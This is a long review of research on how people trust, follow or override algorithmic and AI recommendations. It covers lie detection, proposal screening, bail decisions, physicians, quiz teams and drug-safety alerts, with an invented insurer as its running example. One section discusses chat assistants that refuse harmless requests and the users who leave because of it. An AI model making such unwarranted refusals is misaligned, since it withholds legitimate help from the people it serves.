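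Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overestimate their ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they could outperform the AI did depart further from it, although the correlation was modest (0.34). The second is that people assume honesty by default and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation. The experiment is a poor test of that worry, because the researchers paid nothing for accuracy and didn't mention any consequences for the people accused. A reviewer who has to tell a customer that his claim looks fraudulent might be warier than these participants, or she might be relieved that the model had already flagged it.

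Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that weakly supports the second possibility. People were reluctant to accuse others without AI support, but those who chose to consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow its accusations than those who saw its predictions automatically. They may already have been suspicious and wanted support, or they may have trusted the algorithm more, since they had chosen to use it.

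### Screening proposals for health innovations

A field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that supports social entrepreneurs, seems to point the other way. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluate 48 real proposals for improving health equity. Screeners decided whether each proposal met a minimum standard for the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning facts could settle them, while others called for personal judgment.

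The researchers compared three conditions, and each screener worked under two of them, chosen at random. In one condition, screeners had no AI. In another, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal. In the third, they saw the recommendation along with a written rationale.

Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI help. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that this was especially true for subjective criteria. Screeners evidently don't resist harsh advice as a rule.

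However, the 9 points don't show that screeners followed rejections more readily than approvals. Suppose that, out of 100 proposals, GPT-4 would fail 30 that screeners working alone would pass, and pass 12 that they would fail. If screeners switched to GPT-4's recommendation on half of each group, they would fail 15 more proposals and pass 6 more, a net increase of 9 failures. Suppose instead that GPT-4 was no stricter than the screeners, and each would fail 20 proposals that the other would pass. If screeners switched on 14 of GPT-4's rejections and 5 of its approvals, the net increase would again be 9, but they would have followed rejections much more readily. To tell these cases apart, you would have to compare how much each kind of recommendation changed decisions on the same proposals.

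In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Rationales made no significant difference when it recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective grounds. A written reason therefore seems to matter most when a rejection rests on judgment rather than facts. The rationale may have persuaded screeners that the proposal was weak, or given those who already had doubts a respectable way to express them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues also warn that rationales may lead screeners to reject promising but unconventional proposals.

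The researchers tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with an objective reason for failure were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale to read. Looking closely may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have looked closely because they already disagreed.

Mistakes in screening proposals also have different consequences from mistakes in catching liars. Rejecting a proposal early disappoints the applicants but doesn't accuse them of anything, and passing a weak one makes more work for the next evaluators. A screener whose job is to narrow the pool therefore has reason to welcome a recommendation to reject.

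### How a penalty moves the reviewer's cut-off

A recommendation can change a decision even if it gives the reviewer no new information about the case. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it. An organisation might audit people who override recommendations, or colleagues might be less forgiving of a mistake that following the recommendation would have avoided. The reluctance could also be purely psychological. If people compare outcomes with what would have happened had they followed the recommendation, and feel losses more strongly than gains, a mistake will feel worse when they made it by overriding the recommendation than when they made it by following it.

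The model extends the earlier rule that a reviewer rejects a claim when p, the probability of a breach, exceeds C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]. Here, p is her estimate after taking the recommendation into account.

Now add a penalty, B, for any mistake that goes against the recommendation. If the model recommends rejection and she pays a claim that turns out to be a breach, the mistake costs her C(miss) + B. She therefore rejects when

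p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss) + B]

If the model recommends payment and she rejects a sound claim, the mistake costs her C(false alarm) + B. She then rejects when

p > [C(false alarm) + B] / [C(false alarm) + B + C(miss)]

Suppose she gives both kinds of mistake a cost of 1. Without a penalty, her cut-off is 50 percent. A penalty of 1 lowers it to 33 percent after a recommendation to reject and raises it to 67 percent after a recommendation to pay. A penalty of 3 moves the two cut-offs to 20 and 80 percent. Suppose the model flags a claim and, after reading the file and considering the flag, she puts the chance of a breach at 40 percent. Without a penalty, she would pay the claim. With a penalty of 1, she would reject it, although she still thinks it is probably sound.

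The penalty for overriding the model may depend on the direction of the override. An insurer may discover that it has paid a fraudulent claim and find in its records that the model had recommended rejection. A customer whose valid claim is rejected may complain, but may also give up, in which case nobody learns of the mistake. The reviewer then has much more to fear from overriding a recommendation to reject than from overriding a recommendation to pay. If the model is strict, that fear would push her towards the model's criterion even if she disagreed with it.

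McLaughlin and Spiess use a simple example that makes it possible to calculate the damage. The reviewer and the model each see a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the claim is a breach if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The model recommends rejection when its own number is above one half. If both kinds of mistake cost 1, the results are:

| | Mistakes per 100 claims | Overrides of "reject" that are correct |
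|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 25 | n/a |
| Recommendation, no penalty | 12.5 | 75% |
| Penalty of 2 for wrongly overriding "reject" | 14.1 | 87.5% |
| Overwhelming penalty for wrongly overriding "reject" | 18.75 | no overrides |
| Overwhelming penalty for wrongly overriding either recommendation | 25 | no overrides |

A moderate penalty makes the reviewer's overrides more accurate but her decisions worse overall, because she still overrides when she's nearly sure and stops overriding when she's only probably right. An insurer that judged its reviewers by the accuracy of their overrides would conclude that the penalty was working. With overwhelming penalties in both directions, she contributes nothing, and the insurer does no better than if it had given her no advice.

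McLaughlin and Spiess show that, in their model, a larger penalty never improves decisions from the organisation's point of view, and that any recommendation can be worse than none. They suggest making the algorithm less likely to give the recommendation that people follow too readily, and withholding recommendations when it is unsure.

These results assume that the reviewer would otherwise weigh mistakes as the organisation does. If she was already too lenient, some fear of overriding a strict model could bring her closer to what the organisation wants. Whether that improves decisions depends on whether the organisation is right about how bad each mistake is.

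### Release recommendations in Kentucky

Blame can also make a lenient decision easier. Albright assumes that a judge pays a reputational price when a defendant she released is rearrested or misses court. If she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved. A recommendation to release him offers some cover, because the judge can point to the people who wrote it. In Albright's model, she forgoes money bail when

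P(misconduct) × cost of blame < P(jail if she sets bail) × cost of jailing him

Suppose a defendant has a 50 percent chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and a release that goes wrong is five times as bad for her as jailing someone. She will release him without money bail only if his risk of misconduct is below 0.5 × 1 / 5, or 10 percent. If the recommendation takes away half the blame, the limit rises to 0.5 × 1 / 2.5, or 20 percent, even though she hasn't learned anything about the defendant.

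Kentucky's June 2011 law provides a test of this idea because it added release recommendations to risk categories that judges could already see. The change should have had no effect if recommendations matter only because they convey information, but it should have made release without money bail more common if they shift blame.

Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. The broader of two comparisons is between low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, and high-risk defendants, who didn't. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group, from 31 percent, with no similar rise in the second. McKay's account attributes this 50 percent increase to defendants just below the high-risk line, but in Albright's paper it is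 an average across all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

The narrower comparison covers defendants near that line, which separates scores of 13 and 14. After the law, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more likely just below the line than just above it. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because defendants just above the line also had a worse label and more often had a previous felony conviction. But those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Of defendants with a score of 14, 16 percent got release without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent over that rate.

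The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had been using it in about 80 percent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

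Another check looked only at people any judge would recognise as low risk: those facing only misdemeanour charges, with a score of zero. Judges could have learned almost nothing from hearing "low risk", but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. I think this is the most convincing part of the analysis, because the narrower comparison relies on less than three months of data from before the law.

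These results don't show that blame was the reason. Judges may have deferred to the legislature's authority, or taken the recommendation as a sign of how the state wanted them to weigh jail against risk. Overriding also took slightly more effort because judges had to give a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability, and supports that reading with anecdotes. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

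The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose 15 percentage points, from 31 percent to about 46 percent. Judges therefore still overrode the recommendation more often than they followed it.

### Detention recommendations before an election

If blame matters, judges should be more likely to follow recommendations to detain when they are more exposed to criticism. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this using competitive partisan elections for judges. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety.

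The timing fits the blame explanation well, since the algorithm wasn't more informative during those few months. But a judge who fears the voters might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. The algorithm recommends detaining the defendants who look most dangerous, so it's hard to tell whether judges are following it or avoiding the releases most likely to end up in the news. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, an earlier paper by the same economists, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. As Albright notes, it also found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, which offers some support for this alternative explanation.

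The election study's appendix also gives an unusually clear picture of how judges treat harsh and lenient recommendations. It covers 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election. According to Angelova and colleagues, the outcomes were:

| | Share of cases | Released before trial | Detained until the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended detention | 20% | 67% | 33% |
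| Algorithm recommended release | 80% | 88% | 12% |

Judges departed from 67 percent of the recommendations to detain but only 12 percent of the recommendations to release. This gap mostly reflects how rarely these judges detained anyone, rather than resistance to harsh advice. They released 84 percent of all defendants. If they had ignored the algorithm and released the same share of each group, they would have departed from 84 percent of the detention recommendations and 16 percent of the release recommendations.

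The algorithm wasn't much stricter than the judges overall. It recommended detention for 20 percent of defendants, and 16 percent stayed in jail. If the two had ranked defendants in the same order, they would have conflicted in about 4 percent of cases. They actually conflicted in 23 percent, so most of the disagreement was about which defendants to detain rather than how many.

### Why jail populations may not follow

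The American Constitution Society's brief found that risk-assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia did little or nothing to reduce incarceration. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". Both findings seem hard to reconcile with a 50 percent rise in lenient bail decisions.

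The difference between money bail and jail accounts for some of this. About 90 percent of Kentucky defendants were at low or moderate risk, so a 15-point rise in the share of them avoiding money bail means that roughly 13 or 14 more of every 100 defendants avoided it. Many of them could have paid. If a third could not, the recommendation would have kept between four and five of every 100 defendants out of jail. The true number could be smaller, because judges may have followed the recommendation mainly when they would otherwise have set bail the defendant could afford. Some of those released may also have missed court and gone to jail later.

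The effect could also have faded after Albright's data end, two years after the law took effect. Judges might have gone back to their old habits if they found that the legislature's recommendation did little to protect them from blame, for example when a news story about a released defendant named them.

Kentucky's law complicates this explanation because, besides changing bail, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That should have kept some people out of jail whatever judges did. If incarceration still hardly fell, either something else must have been pushing it up or the reforms must have affected fewer people than expected. Albright's comparison can't show which, because it excludes those offences and measures only the judge's initial decision.

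The review's conclusion may also reflect differences between tools. Many give judges a risk score but no recommendation, and a score protects judges from blame less than an explicit recommendation does. Albright cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in which release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the recommendations, but it suggests they can have large effects outside Kentucky.

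The lie-detector experiment and the court studies differ most in what the decision-maker stood to lose. Loconte and colleagues' participants faced no consequences, and the AI influenced them to a broadly similar degree whether it judged someone to be lying or truthful. A judge usually has more to fear from releasing someone than from detaining him. Release is safer for her if the AI recommended it and riskier if the AI recommended detention, so either recommendation can be hard to ignore.

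None of these studies randomly assigned who would take the blame. An insurer could do so fairly easily by telling some reviewers that it will audit payments made against the model's advice, telling others that it will audit rejections made against it, and giving a third group no warning. If the groups gave similar estimates of the chance of a breach but made different decisions, the insurer would know that its audits had changed their cut-offs but not their beliefs about the claims.

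## How repeated disagreement changes trust

A reviewer who works with the same model for months sees it handle thousands of claims, and each disagreement can change how she treats its next recommendation. What she learns depends on whether she finds out how the claims turned out.

If she does, she can keep a tally of the model's right answers and add it to what she believed at the start:

estimated accuracy = (right before + right since) / (total before + total since)

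The "before" figures express her initial belief as if it came from cases she had seen. Suppose her belief is equivalent to having seen the model get 8 of 10 claims right, and it then gets 16 of the next 20 right. Her estimate stays at 80 percent, or (8 + 16) / (10 + 20), because she expected four mistakes in 20 claims. If her initial belief were equivalent to having seen the model get 49 of 50 right, the same 20 claims would lower her estimate from 98 percent to 93. It is therefore reasonable for someone who expected near perfection to lose some trust after a mistake.

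Without feedback, she may count agreements instead. If the model agrees with her on only 10 of the 20 claims and she counts every disagreement as the model's mistake, her estimate of its accuracy is (8 + 10) / 30, or 60 percent, even though the model was right on 16 of the 20.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on what people do after seeing an algorithm's results. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how successful real business students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data. Some participants first made 15 forecasts and saw the correct answers, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the answers, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own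 forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model outperformed people in all five experiments, but participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. This also happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to drivers who excuse their own bad detour but stop trusting a GPS that suggests one.

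Participants in the first experiment had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. A claims reviewer who can override individual recommendations may therefore tolerate mistakes that would make her abandon a model she always had to follow.

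Competitive quiz players were more often too slow to give up on an AI than too quick. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems they knew only by nicknames. On some questions, an AI could answer without consulting its teammates, and a wrong answer shut the team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One AI answered with 90 percent confidence that "Willy Wonka" was correct when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

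An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams earned more points on average than they would have by leaving their AIs active. Seventy-three percent of their decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment, and 18 percent came earlier.

The "ideal moment" assumes perfect knowledge of how each AI will answer, so some of the delay is the time it takes to gather evidence. The AIs were also wrong in 29 percent of their attempts to answer, compared with 20 percent for people, so muting them was often sensible. The tournament therefore shows that people can track a model's accuracy when they quickly learn whether each answer was right, but not that they would forgive mistakes by a model that outperforms them, as Dietvorst and colleagues' model did.

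### Physicians who didn't learn from their patients

Quick feedback doesn't always correct trust in a bad system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute asked 223 physicians to treat imaginary patients with an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

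The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug.

| | Drug works equally well for both groups | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
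| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "less sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look accurate in the first experiment. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65 percent of that group would have recovered, compared with 48 percent of the others. Anyone who compared those two rates would have concluded the AI was right. A physician could discover the mistake only by comparing the treated patients in the two groups.

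That can't explain the second experiment, where recovery rates were the same in both groups. The physicians may have counted successes there. On average, they would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, but only about 8 of the others. They would also have left only 6 or 7 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, giving them few chances to notice that these patients recovered just as often without the drug.

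A claims department could make the same mistake. Suppose a model flags claims at random and 10 percent of claims are fraudulent. If investigators examine 80 of 100 flagged claims and 20 of 100 unflagged ones, they will find about eight fraudulent claims in the flagged group and two in the other. The model will seem to detect fraud, although investigators found more among the flagged claims only because they examined more of them.

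The physicians had no prior knowledge of the invented disease, no patient histories, and no initial reason to doubt the AI. The experiment therefore measured whether they learned from outcomes, and is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an AI that contradicted their own diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which experienced physicians resisted incorrect AI advice on a diagnostic task better than medical students did. The two findings are compatible if physicians catch an AI's mistakes mainly by using what they already know.

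### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Their 301 online participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer, without being told which answers were right.

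For the first 20 predictions, the researchers chose cases on which people in a pilot study had mostly given the same answer and felt sure of it. The popular answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. Each participant worked with one of three models, which gave the popular answer 40, 70 or 100 percent of the time. All three models were right in 14 cases, but they differed in which cases they got wrong. The 100 percent model was wrong in the same six cases as the popular answer, while the 40 percent model got those six right and six others wrong.

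Participants then made ten harder predictions, and every group received the same advice. When the advice contradicted their first answer, people who had worked with the most agreeable model followed the advice more often than people who had worked with the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. The pattern was similar whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants therefore relied more on the model that had made the same mistakes as they had than on one that could have corrected them.

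Judging a model by agreement isn't foolish when its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. If she is right with probability h and the model with probability m, then on yes-or-no questions:

agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time will agree 56 percent of the time with a model that is 60 percent accurate, and 74 percent of the time with one that is 90 percent accurate. If she judged the models by how often they agreed with her, she would rank them correctly but underrate the better one by 16 points. She would agree with a perfect model only 80 percent of the time, so a model would have to share some of her mistakes to look more accurate to her than she is.

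Telling people how accurate the model had been largely removed the effect. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 new participants worked with models that, in the first 20 cases, gave the popular answer either 50 or 80 percent of the time and the correct answer either 50 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers then told participants the model's accuracy on those cases. Participants afterwards relied more on the models with 80 percent accuracy, while earlier agreement had no clear effect. An insurer could give its reviewers a similar figure, but only after an audit had established which recommendations were right.

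People's confidence in their own answers also seems to affect how much they rely on a model. In a third experiment, disagreements on questions people felt sure about reduced reliance, but only if they had also felt sure about the questions on which they agreed with the model. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat a confident disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model. The evidence from this experiment is weaker, because the researchers had to exclude almost a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups' levels of agreement comparable.

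### How a correct but stricter model loses trust

Suppose the insurer's reviewers have gradually started paying late claims from customers who were in hospital, while a new model follows the manual perfectly, including its 30-day limit. Out of 1,000 claims, the reviewers and the model both reject 100. The model also recommends rejecting 60 late claims that the reviewers pay.

The two sides agree on 94 percent of claims, but a reviewer is unlikely to give the model much credit for the many routine claims that both would pay. She is more likely to remember its 160 recommendations to reject. If she counts every conflict as the model's mistake, she'll think 60 of those recommendations, or 37.5 percent, were wrong, even though none were wrong according to the manual.

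The reviewer will probably also feel confident, because all her colleagues pay late claims. A model that had learned this habit would make 60 mistakes by the manual's standard, but it would never disagree with her about a late claim, so she would probably trust it more.

If she breaks the policy by paying a late claim, she'll discover the mistake only if someone checks the payment against the manual. Nothing that happens afterwards will reveal it, because the customer really was in hospital and the pipe did burst.

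When the dispute is about facts, reviewers may get some feedback, but it can still be misleading. In the original insurer example, 12 of the 93 extra claims that the strict model flagged were breaches. If reviewers pay all 93 and half of those breaches later come to light, the model will seem to have been right 6 times and wrong 87 times, or in 94 percent of the conflicts. It was actually wrong 81 times, or in 87 percent.

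Those reviewers would still be right to blame the model for most of the conflicts. Agreement is most misleading when the reviewers, rather than the model, have departed from the policy, as with the late claims. Lu and Yin didn't test strictness directly either. In their first experiment, all three models predicted "yes" equally often, so the loss of reliance came from disagreement alone. A strict model mostly disagrees by recommending rejection when reviewers would pay, so reviewers might distrust its recommendations to reject but still accept its recommendations to pay.

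### Agreement between parts of an AI system

People also find it reassuring when parts of an AI system agree with each other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts matched.

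| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts match: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts match: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflict: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing matching verdicts made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, while showing conflicting verdicts made almost no difference. People's accuracy on cars with matching verdicts rose by about 4 percentage points, because the AI was usually right. If it had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have fallen from about 54 to 52.5 percent.

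Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share its errors. Matching assessments are often more likely to be right outside the experiment, and participants had no way of knowing that agreement was uninformative in this case. They also received no feedback from which to learn it. An insurer that displayed a "photo check" and a "document check" from one strict model could likewise make its recommendations to reject look better supported than they were.

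The quiz tournament is a more extreme example. On some questions, teams answered, saw suggestions from two AIs and then chose a final answer. When one AI endorsed a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. The players were experienced, and the researchers found that stronger teams were particularly susceptible.

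### Where attitudes and behaviour diverge

Trust and reliance fell together in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes reported less confidence in it and were less willing to bet on it. Trust and reliance also moved together in Lu and Yin's first experiment, where participants who had worked with the most agreeable model thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, and followed it more.

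Trust in the model and reliance on it no longer rose together once participants knew its accuracy. Among people who learned that their model was 80 percent accurate, those who had agreed with it more still considered it more competent and reliable, but they didn't rely on it more. If anything, they relied on it slightly less, though that difference could easily be chance.

Lu and Yin's explanation is that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. The arithmetic supports this. A model that is right in 16 of 20 cases makes only four mistakes, so a participant who disagreed with it ten times must have been wrong in at least six of those cases. She would therefore have good reason to follow the model even if she liked it less.

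After their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues had physicians rate the AI's reliability, and the average was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who gave higher ratings did not follow the AI's labels significantly more often, and general attitudes towards AI made no significant difference either. With a sample of about a hundred, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship. Still, a hospital that surveyed these physicians about their trust in the AI would have learned little about which of them were withholding a useful drug because of a meaningless label.

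Disagreement could also lower people's opinion of a chatbot without making them doubt their own choices. A survey that found this wouldn't show how they would act, because someone who thinks less of a chatbot may ignore its next advice or follow it anyway.

According to TechCentral.ie, a study in Science found that a single exchange with an approving AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. If the same happens at work, a model that has learned the reviewers' habits could make those habits harder to change.

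Disagreement can also reduce people's trust in the human decision-maker. Penn State researchers gave 135 adults an online therapy session with a "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and offered them a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, participants saw the recommendation as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. Similarly, an insurance customer who learns that the model recommended paying his claim might think worse of the reviewer who rejected it, regardless of which decision was right.

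### When the user can't override the model

When a chat assistant refuses a request, the user has nothing to override. She can reword the request, try another service or give up. Her compliance is weak evidence of trust, because she goes without the answer whether or not she agrees with the refusal.

The experiments above didn't involve refusals, but they suggest how people might react to one they consider unwarranted. A user knows why she is asking, so she will usually be sure that her request is harmless. A refusal therefore contradicts her on something she feels confident about, and disagreements of this kind reduced reliance in part of Lu and Yin's third experiment. She also can't modify the result, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' follow-up, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could. An assistant that lets her explain her purpose or narrow the request might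 therefore lose less of her trust than one that simply refuses.

A user who wrongly disagrees with an assistant's refusal has little chance of discovering her mistake. A claims reviewer can reread the file after an unexpected flag, but the user doesn't see the answer the assistant withheld and may not know the developer's policy. She may conclude that the assistant is faulty even if the policy forbids her request.

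For these users, leaving is the closest equivalent to an override, much as the quiz teams muted AIs that had let them down. This makes surveys of current users misleading, because they miss the people who left. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users receive an unwarranted refusal and 40 of them leave because of it. Of the 960 users who remain, 60 have received such a refusal, or about 6 percent, compared with 10 percent of the original users. The developer would learn more by checking how many people come back after a refusal and whether they rephrase the request.

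## How frequent false alarms make overriding a habit

A reviewer who learns how every claim turns out may still stop reading a strict model's flags, because most of them can be wrong even when the model is good at telling claims apart. How many are wrong depends on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that breach the policy:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

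Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the positive predictive value. The invented insurer's model has a hit rate of 92 percent and a false-alarm rate of 14 percent. When 10 percent of claims are breaches, the model correctly flags 9.2 percent of all claims and wrongly flags 12.6 percent, so 42 percent of its flags are right. When only 1 percent are breaches, it correctly flags 0.92 percent and wrongly flags 13.86 percent, so about 6 percent of its flags are right.

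The model is equally skilled in both cases, but the second has far more sound claims for each breach. Even if the model caught every breach there, only 6.7 percent of its flags would be right. Raising the cut-off for flagging a claim improves that share more, but the model then misses more breaches. The table shows three models with the same skill (a d' of 2.49) judging 10,000 claims, of which 100 are breaches.

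| Cut-off | Flags | Flags that are right | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strict model's | 1,478 | 6% | 8 |
| The reviewers' | 575 | 14% | 20 |
| High enough for half the flags to be right | 91 | 50% | 55 |

To avoid this trade-off, a model would have to be much better at telling breaches from non-breaches. To catch 92 percent of breaches with half of its flags correct, it would need a false-alarm rate below 1 percent and a d' of about 3.8.

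If checking a flag takes ten minutes, a reviewer using the strict model will spend about 2 hours and 40 minutes for each breach she finds. When 10 percent of claims are breaches, she will spend 24 minutes per breach with the same model. She may reasonably skim flags in the first job and read them carefully in the second.

### Acting on warnings and relying on silence

The strict model is still very useful for clearing claims. Of the 8,522 claims it clears in the table's first row, only 8 are breaches. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which means staying passive when there is no warning. (Reliance usually has a broader sense, which covers following a model whatever it recommends.) In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often warnings are right, and reliance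 only on how often the absence of a warning is right. The reviewer should therefore doubt this model's flags but leave alone the claims it clears.

People don't neatly separate reliance (trusting an alarm's silence) from compliance (responding when it sounds). In an experiment by Dixon and Wickens, pilots flew a simulated drone while an alarm helped them watch for system failures. Frequent misses reduced only the pilots' reliance. Frequent false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

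Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore ran a more sensitive test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. Some students had no aid, while others heard an alert that was always right, one prone to misses, or one prone to false alarms. Both faulty aids were right in 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

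| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Alerts that were right | Seconds to report a failure after a correct alert | Students' d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 0.91 (no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 100% | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 56% | 1.69 | 2.04 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still used it, reporting a failure after 93 percent of its correct alerts and 35 percent of its false ones. But they took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge each time. Even so, they detected failures less well than students with no aid.

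They also relied less on the aid's silence, although it never missed a failure. Before any alert or failure in a trial, their average error in the joystick task was 243, compared with 131 or less for students who had a perfect aid or none. They seem to have kept glancing at the gauge unnecessarily. Students whose aid missed failures also relied less on its silence, but they didn't respond more slowly to its alerts.

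Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable. The sounds may also have distracted this group, which heard many more of them. Each group had at most eight students, and results from other experiments differ on how far the effects spread. In at least one, misses reduced compliance too.

If claims reviewers react as these students did, a strict model could waste their time on claims it cleared as well as on claims it flagged. They might start rereading the cleared claims, and they would have to read over a thousand of them to find one breach.

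### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the most experience with this problem outside the laboratory. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it for allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations with other drugs. Most of the systems in the studies below apply fixed rules rather than learning from data, but they behave much like a strict model. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that many of one system's alerts were correct about the drug but useless for the patient.

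Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, pooled studies of these alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 to over 90 percent.

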